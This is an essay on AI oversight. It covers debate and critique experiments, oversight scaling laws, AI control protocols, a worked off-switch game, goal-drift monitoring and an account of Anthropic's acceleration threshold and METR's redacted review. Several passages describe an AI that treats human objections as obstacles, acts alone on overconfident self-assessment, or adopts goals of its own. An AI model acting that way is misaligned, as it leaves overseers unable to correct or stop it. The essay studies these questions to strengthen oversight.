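Researchers have tried to make reviewers better by giving them AI help. In one approach, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope the judge can more easily see through a false argument when an equally able opponent points out its flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software showed the judges which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker AI models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

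Those judges lacked information, though, and might have done well if they had read the story. An engineer who can see the whole program but can't follow it has a different problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to the engineer's. Weaker models judged debates about maths, programming and logic between more capable models that had no extra information. Debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

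Critique is simpler, because one AI looks for faults in another's work and a person decides which are real. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to people's 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's answers. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who used it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The override condition from the experiments that pair people with AI implies that a critic is useful only if the errors it exposes outweigh the good work it leads people to reject, so people contribute by filtering out its false complaints.

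Both methods may weaken as the gap between judge and model grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger side normally wins about 10 of 11 contests. Even with a chain of intermediate models overseeing one another, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10% for finding flaws planted in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

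These experiments all used models that are now old. Today's models are probably better critics, but their work is also harder to criticise, and we can't tell from the old figures which change matters more. Another approach depends less on the judge keeping up. Li and colleagues describe "AI control" experiments in which a weaker but trusted model, together with a limited number of human audits, oversaw a stronger model that the researchers didn't trust. This made the stronger model safer to use.

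### When an AI gains by letting people stop it

Overseers also need the system to accept their decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot does better by letting a person switch it off. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the robot should defer if the person judges correctly and the robot is unsure whether its action serves the person's goal. Real people make mistakes, so it is useful to ask how many they can make before deferring stops being worthwhile.

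Suppose an AI has a plan that is worth +10 to people with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide. Doing nothing is worth 0. The person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad:

value of acting = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

value of deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

Deferring is better if e is below 6/14, or about 43%. Even someone who is wrong 40% of the time would improve the result, mainly because the harm from a bad plan is three times the benefit of a good one.

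Now suppose the AI learns more about what people want, so that its plans are bad only 1% of the time. Acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so deferring pays only if e is below about 3%. A person who is wrong 5% of the time, which would be excellent for most jobs, now makes the result slightly worse. As long as acting beats doing nothing, the limit is:

e < expected loss / (expected gain + expected loss)

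The expected loss is the probability of a bad plan times the harm it would do. As an AI learns people's values, that probability falls, and so does the AI's reason to defer to them. This conclusion is sound if the AI knows what people want better than they can judge it themselves, because asking them would then make them worse off by their own standards.

The size of the possible harm can outweigh this. If the bad plan were worth −900 instead of −30, with the probability still at 1%, the limit would be about 48%. A company could therefore let an AI tidy its code without approval but require approval to release a new model, even if the AI was equally reliable at both.

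The calculation also assumes that the AI knows how reliable it is. Suppose it believes that 1% of its plans are bad when the true figure is 20%, and the person overseeing it errs 10% of the time. The AI will calculate that it should act alone. But acting alone is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6.6, so requiring it to defer gains 4.6. If the AI's confidence is justified, the same requirement loses 0.72. So the company should insist on deference if it thinks there is more than about a one in seven chance that the AI is this overconfident. The company shouldn't leave that estimate to the AI, because an overconfident AI would get it wrong.

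The game's biggest assumption is that the AI's payoff is whatever the plan is worth to people, and that the AI is unsure only about what that is. A person who stops the plan therefore tells the AI something useful about its own goal. An AI that wanted to finish a project whatever people thought of it would learn nothing about its goal from their objections and would treat them as an obstacle. It might still accept an off switch because people had trained it to, or because it had no choice, but the game's reason for wanting one would not apply. Developers would first have to give the AI the right kind of goal, and they can't use the game to prove that they have succeeded.

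### What a system's own record can't show

Li and colleagues use the term "goal drift" for when an AI stops pursuing its intended goal. They argue that detecting it requires information from outside the system to enter at certain points, which they call anchors.

In one example, a company tells a coding agent to update service A, and the agent connects through an alias, which is an alternative name for a service on the network. If the alias leads to service B instead, and B sends back the same responses A would, the agent's record will look the same as if it had updated A. A monitor that reads only that record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

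This argument is correct, and it matters for a company that has one model review another's logs. Oversight sometimes needs outside information, but that information doesn't have to come from a person. In this case, the fix is an authenticated identity for the service, which a machine can check.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A developer can still test what a system does over a limited period, or use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Li and colleagues accept that it would take a separate argument to show that people can do what the theorem rules out for computers. So the proof is a reason to keep checking systems while they run, whether people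 or AI do the checking.

To decide how often, they divide a long task into steps, such as one round of editing and testing code. If each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then the chance that L steps in a row are all right is p multiplied by itself L times. For a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is:

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and a target of 50%, this gives 13 steps. The chance that 13 steps are all correct is about 51%, and for 14 it is about 49%. At the same target, the agent could go 68 steps between checks with p = 0.99 and 692 with p = 0.999. Raising the target to 90% at p = 0.95 cuts the interval to two steps. The company has to choose the target based on how much risk it is willing to take and how bad a failure would be.

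More frequent checks help only if the checker can find the mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task with eight checks, one after every 13 steps or fewer. If each check finds and repairs 99% of faulty stretches, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If each check repairs only 50%, which might be realistic for a reviewer who struggles to follow the work, the chance could be as high as 89% by the same formula. The formula also assumes that a check never makes correct work wrong, which people often did in the experiments with heart sounds and X-rays. Li and colleagues know this and want each company to measure how well its own checks work.

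### Whether people have to set the goals

Their largest claim is that authorising and revising an AI's goals will always require human judgment, even if machines do all the routine checking. This claim goes beyond their mathematics and rests mostly on their definitions. They consider only systems "that serve human purposes". They define the principal as the person or institution entitled to set the goal, and drift as a departure from the standard the principal has set. An AI that adopted a better goal on its own would therefore count as having drifted, even if everyone liked the result.

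The same reasoning would apply to a business. If a company exists to serve its shareholders' purposes, its managers must get those purposes from the shareholders. This is true by definition, but doesn't show that companies ought to serve only their shareholders. Likewise, someone who thinks a wise enough AI should set its own goals rejects the argument's premise without making a logical mistake, and Li and colleagues give them little reason to accept it.

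Li and colleagues draw an analogy with mathematics. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth about arithmetic, so someone has to accept new axioms from outside it. An AI's goal might similarly need a source outside the AI. However, that source could be a second AI. Li and colleagues would presumably reply that the second AI's authority must ultimately come from people, but that assumes the claim they needed to prove.

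Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. Estlund's argument that knowing better doesn't entitle someone to rule others is more useful here. If it is right, an AI's better judgment about research doesn't entitle it to decide what kind of technology everyone else will live with. But the same argument applies to the executives of an AI company, a small group that most of the affected people never chose. As with public input to the rules of AI models, having some humans in charge isn't enough to show that the right people are in charge.

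People can also set a goal so broad that it leaves most decisions to the AI. If a board tells its AI to "make the next model more useful" and reviews progress once a year, it has authorised the goal, but the AI decides what "useful" means, which experiments to run and which dangers to look into. Li and colleagues would not accept this, because they include research agendas among the goals that people should keep the authority to set. It is hard to say how specific an agenda must be for the people who approve it to have made a real choice.

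### Who decided that Anthropic had met its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace at which AI improves, compared with what the company would expect without much help from AI. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to bring even faster progress.

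On 2 November 2026, Anthropic said in a prospectus for investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The last two statements can both be true, because the amendment was about where the research is heading rather than a single model.

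Counting expected acceleration seems right, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have made it, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But a forecast depends more on judgment, and here the people making that judgment worked for the company whose research it might restrict. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company could also overestimate acceleration, since one that is selling shares might like investors to think its research is speeding up.

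The measures Zinner lists for a company past the threshold are mostly monitoring, testing and reporting. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans more security research, regular tests of whether its models have the goals it intended, and risk reports that outsiders can review. The policy recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

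The November documents warn that Anthropic may lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that the company has no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding. Anthropic was considering changing its policy to keep people in control. So the people responsible for these systems don't yet think they can safely hand over the oversight role, whatever Claude's technical ability.

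### What METR could check

METR examined the evidence but did not decide whether the threshold had been met. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that no one had previously had this much access to Anthropic's data on its research process.

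In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the same report, calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But someone who read only that statement would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was.

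In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR had been more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vague to show much (METR, 2026).

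Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz says it also removed the analysis of what might slow progress down, and Cotra says it removed the reasons for thinking AI is behind the current speed-up. Five days later, Anthropic announced a decision based on what it expected from future models, so the public can't see some of the evidence that matters most to that decision.

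The company says it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a better way to train models could speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference. METR's right to report the redactions helps, because readers at least know that evidence is missing and that METR thinks its conclusions rest on it. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof went further and concluded that a group shouldn't set the rules for its own secrecy. A government body with a legal right to the full report could check the redactions without publishing the secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report, which would get this one document but wouldn't provide a regular check.

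Software could do much of METR's analysis and already did some of it. METR added independence, which depends on who employs the evaluators and who can silence them. It would be a mistake to replace METR with a copy of Claude, even a more accurate one, if Anthropic trained it, ran it and chose what it could publish. An AI that a regulator controlled might do better, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with its answer.

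They would also have to decide quickly. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is about right, Anthropic's researchers did work during METR's 11 weeks that would previously have taken them about two years. Models improved only about twice as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power, but that is enough to make a report on July's models out of date by November.
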